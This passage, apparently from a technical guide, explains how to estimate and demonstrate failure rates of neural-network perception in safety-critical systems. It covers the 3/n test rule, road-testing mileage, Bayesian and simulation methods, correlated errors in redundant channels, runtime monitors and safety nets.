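The last assumption is doubtful. In heavy spray, drivers ahead may brake more often just as the sensors begin to miss their vehicles, and the model would then underestimate the number of collisions. Oboril and colleagues also found that the drone recordings were too limited to represent even the normal range of speeds on German motorways.

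For PointPillars, the model predicts a serious collision every 25 minutes. That figure counts each of the 17 missed frames as a separate error, or about 12 errors an hour. The 17 frames belong to three misses, and counting each miss once raises the time between collisions to about 2.3 hours. Oboril and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives one miss of 500 frames the same weight as 100 misses of five frames, and they plan to include duration in a later version.

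Neither figure represents a car fit for sale. PointPillars is an academic detector that finds about 90% of objects, and it was using laser scans alone. Oboril and colleagues used other driving data because they lacked a large enough set of motorway recordings, and they assumed that every missed vehicle was stationary while the automated car drove at the speed limit. The calculation shows how to use the model but does not measure the gap between real cars and their target.

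### A reactor protection system

The conversion is much shorter for functions that have only one chance to work. Suppose a network reads a nuclear reactor's instruments and decides whether to shut the reactor down, and the plant's operator claims that this shutdown function fails on no more than one demand in 10,000. If the network makes one decision per dangerous disturbance and gets 1% of them wrong, it fails on one demand in 100, which is 100 times the claimed limit. With one disturbance a year, the reactor would fail to shut down about once a century, instead of at most once in 10,000 years.

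The gap is only two orders of magnitude, because there is no frame rate to multiply by and other barriers back up the shutdown system.

However, the 1% must be an error rate for dangerous disturbances. If the reactor is in danger for one minute a year, a network that always outputs "normal" would be right in 99.9998% of all minutes but would fail on every demand. Accuracy measured during ordinary operation therefore can't be used to estimate the probability of failure on demand, and data from real disturbances are scarce.

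The designers could run the network on three inputs per demand and have the function fail only if it is wrong on all three. If the errors were independent, a 1% error rate per input would give a failure rate of one in a million demands, well within the claim. But if half the errors came from a type of disturbance that the network never recognises, the function would still fail on at least 0.5% of demands, or 50 times too often.

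### False alarms

A system can also react when there is no danger. A needless reactor shutdown, for example, costs money and puts stress on the plant. For cars, BMW's framework has a safety requirement for unnecessary braking that is separate from the requirement to avoid obstacles.

False alarms need a different calculation from misses because a network can raise a false alarm at any time but can miss a danger only when there is one. If the reactor's network checked the instruments every second and gave a false alarm on 1% of checks, it would order 36 needless shutdowns an hour. To limit these to one every ten years, it could give a false alarm on only about one check in 300 million, compared with the permitted miss rate of one in 10,000. Multiplying by the frame rate, as Lohn did, is a natural starting point for false alarms.

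Designers can relax the limit by requiring an alarm to persist before the system acts on it. Oboril and colleagues leave false alarms out of their motorway calculation because a brief one does little harm. In their traffic data, an alarm would have to last more than a second and cause continuous emergency braking to have a noticeable effect. At 130 km/h, a one-second false alarm leads to a serious collision only if the car behind is less than 20 metres away, a gap of about half a second.

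A budget for false braking uses the same formula as a budget for misses. If a company tolerated one serious rear-end collision in a million hours, and another car followed closely enough to collide 1% of the time, its cars could make one false stop hard enough to cause such a collision every 10,000 hours. At ten images a second, that is one false stop in 360 million images. The network would have to make the same mistake in ten or more images in a row to cause a stop, so isolated false alarms could be far more common.

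Pai's fault tree treats falsely confirming a sign and failing to confirm one as two forms of the same malfunction. He sets no per-image limit for false reports, and he admits that leaving out false alarms makes his requirements too optimistic. His six-out-of-twelve rule would filter out most random false reports. If the network wrongly reported a sign in 1% of images, independently each time, the probability of six false reports in a given set of twelve would be about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰. At ten images a second, with a new set beginning at every image, this would produce at most 3 × 10⁻⁵ false warnings per hour of taxiing.

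Lowering the threshold reduces missed signs but increases false warnings. If five detections were enough, a network with a 10% miss rate would overlook signs about 15 times less often and give false warnings about 85 times as often.

These figures again assume independent errors. Pai assumes the airport has no other objects that the network could mistake for a No Entry sign. The network might mistake a round red advertisement beside a taxiway for the sign in all twelve images, and the rule would then confirm a sign that is not there. If an aircraft passed one such object every 100 hours of taxiing, the pilots would get a false warning every 100 hours, even if the network made no random errors.

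## Showing by test that a failure rate is met

The failure rates that Pai and Salay and colleagues calculated depend on assumptions about how errors cluster, which cannot be checked by calculation alone. Engineers can check the rates directly by running the whole function in realistic conditions and counting its failures. This works well for modest targets, but testing for a rate of one failure in a billion hours would take centuries, and engineers have argued since the early 1990s about what other evidence could replace it.

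### The 3/n rule

If a function has the same probability p of failing in every trial, and the trials are independent, the probability that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A trial can be an hour of operation, a mile of driving or one demand.

After a test with no failures, the tester wants to know how high p could still be. The usual convention is to reject any value of p that would have made such a clean result less than 5% likely. The highest remaining value satisfies

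(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the left side is almost exactly e⁻ⁿᵖ, and e⁻³ is about 0.05. So np is about 3, and

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

At 95% confidence, n trials without a failure support a failure rate no higher than about 3/n. This means that a function with a higher failure rate would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test, not that there is a 95% chance the rate is below the limit.

Turned round, the rule gives the failure-free operation that each target requires:

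| Target | Failure-free operation | Time for 1,000 units running without pause |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ per hour | 300,000 hours | 12.5 days |
| 10⁻⁶ per hour | 3 million hours | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour | 30 million hours | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁸ per hour | 300 million hours | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion hours | 342 years |

Targets set per demand are much easier to test. Showing that a function fails on no more than one demand in 10,000, as SIL 4 requires, takes 30,000 demands without a failure. A test rig that produced one realistic demand a minute would finish in three weeks.

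A function that only just meets its target will almost certainly fail the test. A function whose true failure rate is half the limit has a 22% chance of completing the test without a failure, and one at a tenth of the limit still has only a 74% chance. Developers who want to pass therefore need a function whose failure rate is far below the limit.

### What one failure does to the total

If the test produces one failure, the tester has to ask how likely a bad function would be to fail no more than once. With m as the expected number of failures, the condition becomes

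e⁻ᵐ × (1 + m) = 0.05

which gives m ≈ 4.7 instead of 3. A target of one failure in a billion hours then takes 4.7 billion hours, or about 540 years for a thousand units. With two failures it takes 6.3 billion.

The tester has to choose the pass rule in advance. If a test planned for 3 billion hours is extended to 4.7 billion after a failure, a bad function gets a second chance to pass. A function with a failure rate exactly at the limit would pass this two-stage test 7.6% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

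These totals also assume that the developers do not change the function after it fails. If they repair it, it is a new function, and the count should in principle restart from zero.

### The classic arguments about software

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, or 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. A program that just met this target would run for more than a million years on average before failing. Ten thousand copies running together would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure, which is too few for a good estimate.

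Some researchers hoped to shorten the wait with reliability growth models, which estimate a repaired program's failure rate by extrapolating from the bugs that testers have already found and removed. Butler and Finelli of NASA fitted one to a program whose failure probability fell from 0.98 per input to 0.0008 over six stages of debugging. At ten inputs a second, their target allows 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ failures per input. The model predicted that the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet it. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years, because a bug that rare hardly ever causes a failure.

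They did find an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely in use but can be given them quickly in testing. The test is then much shorter than the period of use it represents. If a system receives one input a month and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, the expected testing time to the first failure falls to 16 days. A reactor's protection system is closer to this case than a car's camera is. But systems that receive inputs rarely usually need more computing time for each one, and testers also have to work out whether each answer is right.

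Testing two versions of a program separately and multiplying their failure rates does not solve the problem either, because the versions may not fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both versions will fail together once in ten billion hours. If they actually fail together once in ten million hours, the calculated rate is a thousand times too low, and a test lasting a hundred years would probably still show no joint failure.

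Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that an observer who starts with no opinion about a program, and watches it run for t hours without failing, should give it even odds of running another t hours without failing. Even odds of another billion hours therefore require a billion hours of observation. Someone who tests for only 1,000 hours can justify even odds of a million more only if they held essentially that belief before the test.

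They do not think the target is absurd. By their figures, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft whose critical system fails at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour has about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure in 30 years. That implies about 100 million hours of operation, a thirtieth of what the 3/n rule requires, so the fleet could retire before anyone had shown that the system met the target.

In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) judged that their message still held, but objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand. The failure rate that a test can support depends on the system and on how much testing its developer can pay for. Ashmore (2014) similarly argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case but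 probably not in every case.

The statistics apply equally to neural networks because they use only the program's inputs and outputs. A network's error rate of 1% is easy to measure, since a few thousand images produce dozens of errors. It is hard to prove by observation a developer's claim that the system around the network keeps those errors from causing more than one failure in a billion hours.

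### 275 million miles without a death

Road vehicles have a much looser benchmark, the record of human drivers. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, asked how far automated cars would have to drive to match it. Americans suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the 3/n rule, showing that a car does no worse takes

3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

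without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. At that speed the human rate is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, so even a target some 270 times looser than aviation's was beyond a test fleet of that size.

That is the least demanding test. Estimating a similar death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because the estimate requires data on about 96 deaths. If the cars really are 20% safer than human drivers, having an 80% chance of demonstrating an improvement would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. For cars that are only 5% safer, it would take 215 billion miles.

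Deaths are the hardest outcome to test because they are the rarest. Kalra and Paddock calculate that showing a match with the human rate of reported crashes would take only 1.6 million miles without a crash. *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle* (Bishop, 2016), a mailing-list reply to their report, suggests using crashes as the measure, since seat belts and air bags will still prevent deaths in many of them. Bishop had in mind a million miles, which a hundred cars could cover in a year.

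His suggestion makes testing practical, but it assumes that an automated car's crashes are no deadlier than a human driver's. A car that avoided minor bumps in car parks but occasionally failed to see a stopped lorry on a motorway could have a low crash rate and still have a high death rate.

### Combining the test with earlier evidence

Bayesian statistics uses what the developer knew before the test, which the 3/n rule ignores. The assessor starts with a prior, which is a judgment of how likely each possible failure rate is, and updates it with the test results. After a test with few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and an assessor may choose a convenient one without being able to defend its details.

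Conservative Bayesian inference reduces this danger. The assessor states only a belief they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the rate is below some figure. The method then finds the prior consistent with that belief that gives the least favourable answer.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applies it to RAND's problem. Suppose a company is 90% confident before road testing that its car is a hundred times safer than human drivers. The least favourable prior then assigns 90% probability to a car that only just reaches this goal and 10% to a car slightly worse than a human driver. The odds in favour of the good car are 9 to 1, but 95% confidence requires 19 to 1.

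After 69 million miles, the good car would have had a 99% chance of causing no deaths and the bad car a 47% chance. A clean record is therefore about 2.1 times as likely with the good car, which raises the odds to

9 × 2.1 ≈ 19

So the company needs 69 million miles, compared with RAND's 275 million. If it starts with only 10% confidence that it has reached the goal, it needs 476 million miles by the same calculation.

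The saving comes almost entirely from the prior. A car slightly worse than a human driver would pass the 69-million-mile test nearly half the time, so passing raises the company's confidence only from 90% to 95%. A single death would raise the requirement to about 1.6 billion miles under Zhao and colleagues' formula, but to about 435 million under RAND's method. The 1.6 billion figure depends on Zhao and colleagues' assumption that no car can do better than one death in 10¹⁵ miles. No amount of testing under this prior can support a rate better than the original goal.

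The argument then depends on what justifies the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple safety subsystem without machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, could justify it, because engineers can verify such a subsystem by conventional methods. A good track record would be a weak basis. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a method with n successes in n earlier projects has a probability of (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2) of succeeding in the next. Reaching 90% would take eight earlier cars that all met the goal, and showing that even one of them met it would take about 27 billion miles without a death.

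The method is better suited to less extreme targets. Zhao and colleagues give the example of vehicles that inspect offshore rigs, for which a company might claim a rate of one failure per 1,000 miles. With 90% prior confidence that the true rate is ten times lower, fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles would be enough to support the claim, compared with 3,000 under the 3/n rule.

### Simulating the dangerous cases

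Most hours of driving are uneventful, and a simulator can skip them. Suppose that a pedestrian steps out at close range once in 10,000 hours of driving, and that the simulated car gets through 30,000 such encounters without a collision. By the 3/n rule, it collides in at most one encounter in 10,000, so the collision rate is at most

10⁻⁴ per encounter × 10⁻⁴ encounters per hour = 10⁻⁸ per hour

Meeting 30,000 of these pedestrians on real roads would take 300 million hours.

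Rare-event sampling concentrates the test further. In importance sampling, a common form of it, the tester makes difficult cases more frequent in the simulator than on the road and then gives each failure a smaller weight to compensate. Suppose that low sun affects one encounter in 1,000, but the tester includes it in half of 10,000 simulated encounters. The car misses 50 pedestrians, all in low sun. Each miss gets a weight of 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated miss rate on the road is

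(50 × 0.002) ÷ 10,000 = 10⁻⁵

With encounters drawn at their natural frequency, the tester would have needed about five million to see 50 misses.

However, the same test contained only 5,000 encounters without low sun. No misses in 5,000 encounters supports a miss rate no lower than 6 × 10⁻⁴, which is sixty times the estimate. The estimate is credible only if the tester has another reason to believe that nearly all misses happen in low sun. Importance sampling measures a known weakness efficiently, but it can badly underestimate the danger from a weakness nobody has thought of.

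Both calculations also assume that the tester knows how often the dangerous cases occur on the road, and that the network reacts to simulated images as it would to real ones. A network might recognise a computer-drawn pedestrian easily and miss a real one in a wet coat. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible. The main doubt then concerns the test equipment and the program or person that judges each answer. Wrong labels cause the same problem in tests on real images.

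Hardware engineers can also save time by heating, shaking or overloading a part until it breaks, then calculating its life under normal conditions. Goldman and Tsotsos point out that this works only when engineers understand how the stress causes the failure. Engineers usually lack that understanding for neural networks. Darkening an image may reveal errors, but no accepted formula relates their number to the error rate in ordinary daylight.

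### Why the trials must resemble real use

The 3/n rule holds only if the trials are a fair sample of the conditions in which the function will operate. For example, a million failure-free hours on dry roads provide almost no evidence about the failure rate in snow.

Goldman and Tsotsos argue that image test sets fail this requirement. Developers typically choose a list of classes and fill each with pictures from search engines or their own cameras. Pictures that are not online, or that nobody thought to take, have no chance of selection. If the selected pictures are easier than the rest, the measured accuracy is too high. For a population of N possible images and a test set of n, the typical size of the resulting error is

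correlation × √((N − n) ÷ n) × σ

The correlation is between whether an image is in the test set and whether the network gets it right. σ measures how much accuracy varies from image to image and is at most 0.5. In one of their examples, the test set contains half of all possible images and the correlation is 0.1. The measured accuracy may then be off by 5 percentage points, which is no better than testing on 100 randomly chosen images.

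From this they conclude that an estimate within 5 points requires half of all possible images, perhaps 5 × 10¹⁹. That conclusion goes too far because the correlation cannot stay at 0.1 as the test set shrinks. An inequality in their paper limits the correlation to about three in a million for a billion images out of 10²⁰. A small test set may still give quite an accurate estimate, and the formula shows only that its size does not guarantee one.

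Their main point still holds despite this objection. Suppose a network misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 10% at night, and 30% of the pedestrians it will meet appear at night. Its true miss rate is 3.7%. If only 5% of the pedestrians in the test set appear at night, the measured rate will be about 1.45%. Collecting ten times as many pictures in the same way will make the measurement more precise, but it will still be about 1.45%. A developer can correct for the imbalance by weighting, as in the earlier weather example, but only if someone has noticed it.

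The best solution is to test on randomly sampled images instead of chosen ones. Goldman and Tsotsos accept that all the X-rays a hospital takes in a year can serve as a random sample of its X-rays, provided that the X-rays change little from year to year. A company could likewise record all the images from its fleet's cameras. At ten images a second, a thousand cars driving eight hours a day would produce 288 million images a day, far too many to label, but people could label a random selection.

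The selection has to remain random. If the cars save only the moments when the network reports low confidence or the driver brakes hard, the recordings will leave out pedestrians whom the network missed with high confidence and who happened to step back in time. The sample also represents only that fleet's roads, seasons and cameras. A company that moves from Arizona to Norway has to collect new recordings or assume that the two places are alike.

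Choosing encounters at random removes selection bias but does not reduce the number needed. Thirty thousand such encounters without a miss support a claim that the miss rate is at most one in 10,000. Supporting a rate of one in a billion would take three billion encounters without a miss.

### What an update does to the evidence

Developers change neural networks often, and after each change the old test results may no longer apply. Littlewood and Strigini argue that a repair to ordinary software can introduce a new fault, and that nothing limits how much worse it could be than the old one. In their view, the only direct evidence that a repair has done no harm is another long period without failures.

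Retraining a network can change its output for any input, including those it used to get right. If a fleet drives three million hours a year without a failure and its software stays the same, those hours can support a claimed failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour. If the company releases a new network every six weeks, each version collects only about 350,000 hours, which supports a rate of about 9 × 10⁻⁶. Adding the hours of all versions together assumes that no update made the car worse. Zhao and colleagues observe that a serious failure may also force a redesign that makes the earlier data obsolete.

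Recordings keep some of their value after the network changes, because developers can run the new network on the old images and count its errors within days. This works for error rates but less well for failures of the whole car, because a car that brakes earlier will record different images from then on. If the developers also train the new network on the recordings, they can no longer use those recordings to test it.

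Evidence about the whole vehicle best carries over to a new version of the network when an unchanged safety subsystem is mainly responsible for preventing accidents. Zhao and colleagues accept that the overall failure rate might then stay roughly constant, but add that a new network makes different mistakes, which the subsystem may be worse at catching.

They also tested reliability growth models on 51 months of public road data from Waymo's self-driving cars, to forecast how often human drivers would have to take over. After checking and correcting the forecasts, they considered the models useful for planning tests. They warn against treating the take-over rate as a measure of safety, since a company could lower it by discouraging its drivers from taking over.

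### Signs of a weak test claim

Several faults are easy to spot in a published test result:

- It gives no confidence bound. "No failures in 10,000 hours" may sound like a failure rate of zero, but it supports only 3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. Goldman and Tsotsos note that papers on deep learning do not routinely report confidence intervals. The level matters too. Kalra and Paddock mention that carmakers sometimes use 50% confidence for components, which takes less than a quarter of the testing that 95% does.
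- It counts frames as independent trials. Ten hours of video at ten images a second contain 360,000 frames, which would seem to support an error rate of 8 × 10⁻⁶. If only 40 pedestrians appeared, there were 40 trials, and a clean result supports a miss rate of about 7% per pedestrian. Salako (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warns that in the worst case even slight correlation between failures can make a reliability claim dangerously optimistic.
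- The developers tuned the network on the test set. Suppose that they try 100 versions, each with a true error rate of 1%, on the same 10,000 images. If the versions err independently, the best will appear to have an error rate of about 0.75% by luck alone. A fresh test set would give 1% again.
- It leaves out failures that the developers have since repaired. The repaired version may be better, but the hours before the repair belong to the old one, failures included.
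- It does not describe how the developers chose the test conditions. A reader then cannot tell whether the million miles were on city streets or on the same stretch of empty motorway.

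## Reaching the target with redundancy, monitors and abstention

Testing cannot show that a perception network fails less than once in a billion hours, and no current network is likely to be that good. Designers therefore try to build systems that tolerate the network's errors. They can add a second channel that does the same job, a monitor that rejects bad outputs, an option for the network to give no answer, or a person who watches the result. Each of these helps only if it works when the network is wrong.

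### Two channels with the same job

Suppose that a car brakes when either of two channels reports a pedestrian, and that each channel misses 1% of pedestrians. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same pedestrian in

0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴

of cases, or one in 10,000. If the second channel misses a tenth of the pedestrians that the first one misses, the result is 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻³, or one in 1,000. Each channel still has a miss rate of 1%, so separate tests of the two channels would not reveal the difference. Engineers speak of a common-cause failure when several channels fail together for the same reason.

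Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, give a formula for two channels with the same error rate p:

P(both wrong) ≈ ρ × p + p²

The correlation ρ is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the channels always err together. For channels with a 1% error rate, it gives:

| Correlation | Share of the first channel's errors that the second repeats | Both wrong |
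|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 2% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 0.09 | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.6 | 60% | 1 in 170 |
| 1 | 100% | 1 in 100 |

Correlation matters more as the channels improve. If each channel errs once in 10,000 inputs, a correlation of 0.01 makes joint errors about 100 times as common as they would be if the errors were independent.

The rule for combining the channels matters too. A car that brakes when either channel reports a pedestrian has fewer misses, but it suffers the false alarms of both. If both channels have to agree before the car brakes, false alarms become rare and misses nearly double. A majority vote among three channels reduces both kinds of error. With independent errors of 1%, the majority is wrong about three times in 10,000. (Voting over successive images from one network is a weaker form of the same idea.)

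### Programs written separately

In the 1970s and 1980s, software engineers hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes the best-known test of that hope, from 1986. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students could not discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their answers with a reference program's.

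The 27 programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average was about 700 failures per million inputs. If programs with these failure rates had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, about ten times as many, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed together.

Some pairs were much worse than the average. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from California failed on all of them too. If the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been less than one. A system that ran both and failed only when both failed would have been no more reliable than the Virginia program alone.

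Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different people into the same mistakes. For example, more than one student overlooked one of the ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier project had already tried out and corrected. Supporters of the method criticized the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately.

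Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, and their results support the original finding. They gave the agents the same specification and tested the 48 programs that passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

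Voting still reduced failures about threefold, from 387 per million tests for the average program to 131 for the average group of three deciding by majority. If programs with the same failure rates had failed independently, a group of three would have failed less than once per million tests, an improvement of several hundredfold or more. About two-thirds of the groups had no failures. A designer who picked one of those would have a better system than the average group, but by the 3/n rule, a million tests without a failure support only an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁶ on the failure rate per input.

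### Networks that err on the same images

Neural networks may make the same mistakes because developers often train them on the same pictures with the same labels. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) compared sixteen standard ImageNet networks and found that they erred on the same images more consistently than human observers did. Consistency was highest among networks from the same design family, but it was also very high between families.

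Gottschalk and colleagues directly measured the correlation between the errors of two small networks, using pairs that read handwritten letters or classified the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10. When both networks had the same training data, the correlation was about 0.71 for letters and 0.74 for photographs. Separate training data lowered it to about 0.58 and 0.65. Giving the two networks different architectures made almost no difference.

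A correlation of 0.58 means that the second network misreads about 62% of the letters that the first one misreads. In the letter test, training the networks on separate data did not reduce the share of letters that both misread. It stayed at about 6.5%, because the networks trained on separate data were individually less accurate.

The researchers also trained pairs with a penalty for sharing errors. A mild penalty lowered the correlation to about 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point, from 93.5%. A much stronger penalty pushed the correlation below 0.3, but this is of little use to a designer because it made some networks worse, and the networks' average accuracy fell from 91% to 72%.

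These were small networks on easy tasks, and not all the evidence agrees. *Seeing eye-to-eye?* (2020) found no significant correlation between the errors of AlexNet and those of two other networks on altered images, though it had few errors to compare when the alterations were mild. According to *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023), classifiers built from image-generating models make more human-like errors, while conventional classifiers make errors similar to one another's. Pairing one of each might therefore reduce shared errors.

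A reviewer should ask what share of the first network's errors the second repeats, with a confidence bound, and should not accept the product of their separate error rates instead. The share should be measured on the same encounters and broken down by conditions such as darkness and rain. The bound matters because if the first network made 100 independent errors and the second repeated none of them, the true share could still be 3%. For object detectors, the developer must also define what counts as a shared error, because two detectors may outline the same person differently. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) proposes metrics for systems that combine multiple detectors but leaves validation on public datasets to future work.

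### Cameras, radar and lidar

Using different types of sensor gives a better reason to expect different errors. A camera records light, a radar records radio echoes, and a lidar measures distance with laser pulses. Darkness weakens a camera without affecting the other two.

Forsberg, Forsberg and Lindén, in *The Importance of a System-Level Approach when Bringing in New Technologies*, apply this idea to a landing aid for bad weather. Infrared cameras may fail to detect LED runway lights, while a sensor that amplifies faint visible light probably detects them much better. Their design therefore uses one network for lights, relying mainly on the amplifier, and another for runway surfaces and markings, relying mainly on infrared. The pilot may continue the descent on the evidence of either network. The researchers have not yet validated the design.

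Different sensors also share weaknesses. Fog scatters laser light as well as visible light. A parked van can hide a child from every sensor on a car's roof. Training labels can also give sensors the same blind spots. If people labelled the lidar data by looking at camera pictures, anyone they overlooked in the pictures will be missing from both sets of labels. And if a single network combines the data from all the sensors, its mistakes can undo the benefit of having several.

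Gottschalk and colleagues tested a toy version with five networks, each trained on digits viewed from a different angle. The average correlation fell to about 0.24, much lower than with identical images. All five networks still misclassified the same digit in about 3% of cases, compared with less than 0.1% for independent networks with the same accuracies.

Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems to carmakers, bases its safety argument for self-driving cars on two subsystems with separate sensors. One uses only cameras and the other only radar and lidar, and the company intends each to perceive the surroundings well enough to drive the car on its own. It claims it can validate the two separately with far less driving than testing the combined system would take.

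Redundancy is attractive because it can reduce the testing needed to show that a system meets its target. Suppose the target is one dangerous joint failure in 100 million hours, and each of two subsystems fails in one hour out of 10,000. If the failures are independent, both subsystems fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours. By the 3/n rule, each subsystem then needs 30,000 hours of testing without a failure, instead of 300 million for the combined system.

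As with separately tested versions of a program, these tests don't show whether the two subsystems fail independently. If the second subsystem repeated just 1% of the first one's failures, the joint failure rate would be a hundred times too high. To show by testing that it repeats no more than one in 10,000, the company would have to observe 30,000 failures of the first subsystem. At one failure every 10,000 hours, that would take 300 million hours, which is the test the argument was meant to avoid.

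Gottschalk and colleagues also show, in general form, that proving the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system. With the correlations they measured, redundancy would cut the test data needed by at most a factor of ten. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli also judged subjective arguments too weak to justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently.

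Physical differences between sensors do not justify multiplying the two subsystems' error rates as if they had no shared causes. A defender of Mobileye's approach can argue for independence from physics rather than statistics, since low sun that dazzles a camera does not dazzle a radar. That is a good argument, but only for the causes engineers have thought of. Testing the subsystems separately is still worthwhile because it shows how good each one is.

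The company, or anyone who makes the same argument, should be able to list the conditions that weaken both subsystems, estimate how often each occurs, and report joint tests in those conditions. A single condition can cause as many joint failures as the target allows. If one driving hour in 1,000 has dense fog, and the subsystems fail together in one of every 100 foggy hours, fog alone causes a joint failure every 100,000 driving hours on average.

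### Splitting an ASIL between channels

The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 lets designers divide a safety requirement between redundant channels and develop each to a lower ASIL. They can split an ASIL D requirement into two at B, one at C and one at A, or one at D and one at QM (quality management), which means ordinary good practice with no ASIL. If QM counts as 0 and A through D count as 1 through 4, the levels after the split always add up to the original one.

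To get the benefit, each channel must be able to meet the original safety requirement by itself, and the channels must be sufficiently independent. Developers have to analyse what could disable both, such as a shared power supply or shared software. For learned components, a reviewer should expect the analysis to include shared training images, labels and any earlier network that both derive from. Two networks trained on the same images would be poor candidates for a split into B and B.

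The split reduces how rigorously each channel must be developed, but the whole function must still meet the same target for random hardware failures.

Splitting an ASIL D requirement into D and QM looks attractive for perception because the network then only has to meet QM, while a simple conventional channel meets D. That channel must prevent the accident whenever the network fails. If it is a radar that reliably detects cars but not pedestrians, the safety claim can cover only cars.

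### Monitors that check the output

A runtime monitor checks a network's outputs while it operates and overrides or discards the bad ones. The monitor can often be much simpler than the network. For example, finding a runway in a hazy picture is hard, but checking whether four points could be the corners of a runway takes only geometry.

The important figure for a monitor is its coverage, the share of dangerous errors that it catches:

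undetected errors = network's errors × (1 − coverage)

If a network errs on 1% of inputs, a monitor that catches 99% of those errors lets through one error per 10,000 inputs. To reduce that to one per million, the monitor must catch 99.99% of them. The system also needs a safe response when the monitor rejects an output, such as warning the pilot to break off the landing.

Before showing the pilot a runway light or marking, the system built by Forsberg and colleagues checks the calculated position of that light or marking against a database of the airport's known layout. In their fault tree, the pilot gets a false reference only if the network's result is wrong and the database entry is corrupt or out of date. The tree omits the case where the network reports a light in the right place without having detected it, which would pass the check because the report would match the database.

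Valentin and colleagues built a monitor for their landing network, which locates the four corners of the runway and predicts how uncertain each location is. The check has three steps:

1. A program calculates the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the four corners, giving less weight to the uncertain ones.
2. It works out where the corners of the real runway would appear in the picture from that position.
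3. It measures the distances between these points and the network's corners, in units of the predicted uncertainty, and rejects the result if they are too large.

The method works because four corners give eight coordinates, while the aircraft's position and orientation have only six unknowns. If one corner is badly placed, there is usually no real position and orientation that could produce all four points. Satellite navigation receivers also use redundant measurements to detect a faulty satellite signal.

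The researchers tested the monitor on 1,261 validation images. On the network's ordinary outputs, the distances followed the pattern that statistical theory predicts. The researchers then simulated an error in which the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres from its true position, and the monitor clearly separated these errors from the ordinary outputs. Even if the monitor caught the error in all 1,261 images, the 3/n rule would support a claim of at most 99.8% coverage, and only for this one simulated error.

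A more serious limitation is that the monitor can detect only errors that make the corners geometrically inconsistent. If the network shifts all four corners to where they would appear from a different position, the geometry fits perfectly and the monitor accepts the wrong position. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the check becomes less effective as the corner errors become more correlated, and that it fails completely if the correlation is perfect. Before relying on the monitor, a reviewer would want to know how often the network makes such errors in practice, especially in fog or at unfamiliar airports.

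### Safety nets

In one special case, a monitor can have complete coverage. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) studied systems that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft. A table gives the correct advice for each combination of distances, directions and speeds, but it needs at least 4 gigabytes of memory. Current flight computers have about half a gigabyte, so researchers have trained networks to reproduce the table in less space.

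A safety net corrects the mistakes this compression introduces. The developers run the network on every entry in the table and store the entries it gets wrong in a smaller table. In flight, the system looks in the smaller table first and uses the network's answer only if it finds nothing there.

| | Horizontal advice | Vertical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in the full table | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
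| Network correct | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Entries in the smaller table | about 7,500 | about 810,000 |
| Total memory | 4.8 MB | 223 MB |

The vertical networks get more than 2% of entries wrong, an ordinary error rate, but the complete system gets none wrong because it includes a table of corrections. A less accurate network would be just as safe but would need a larger table.

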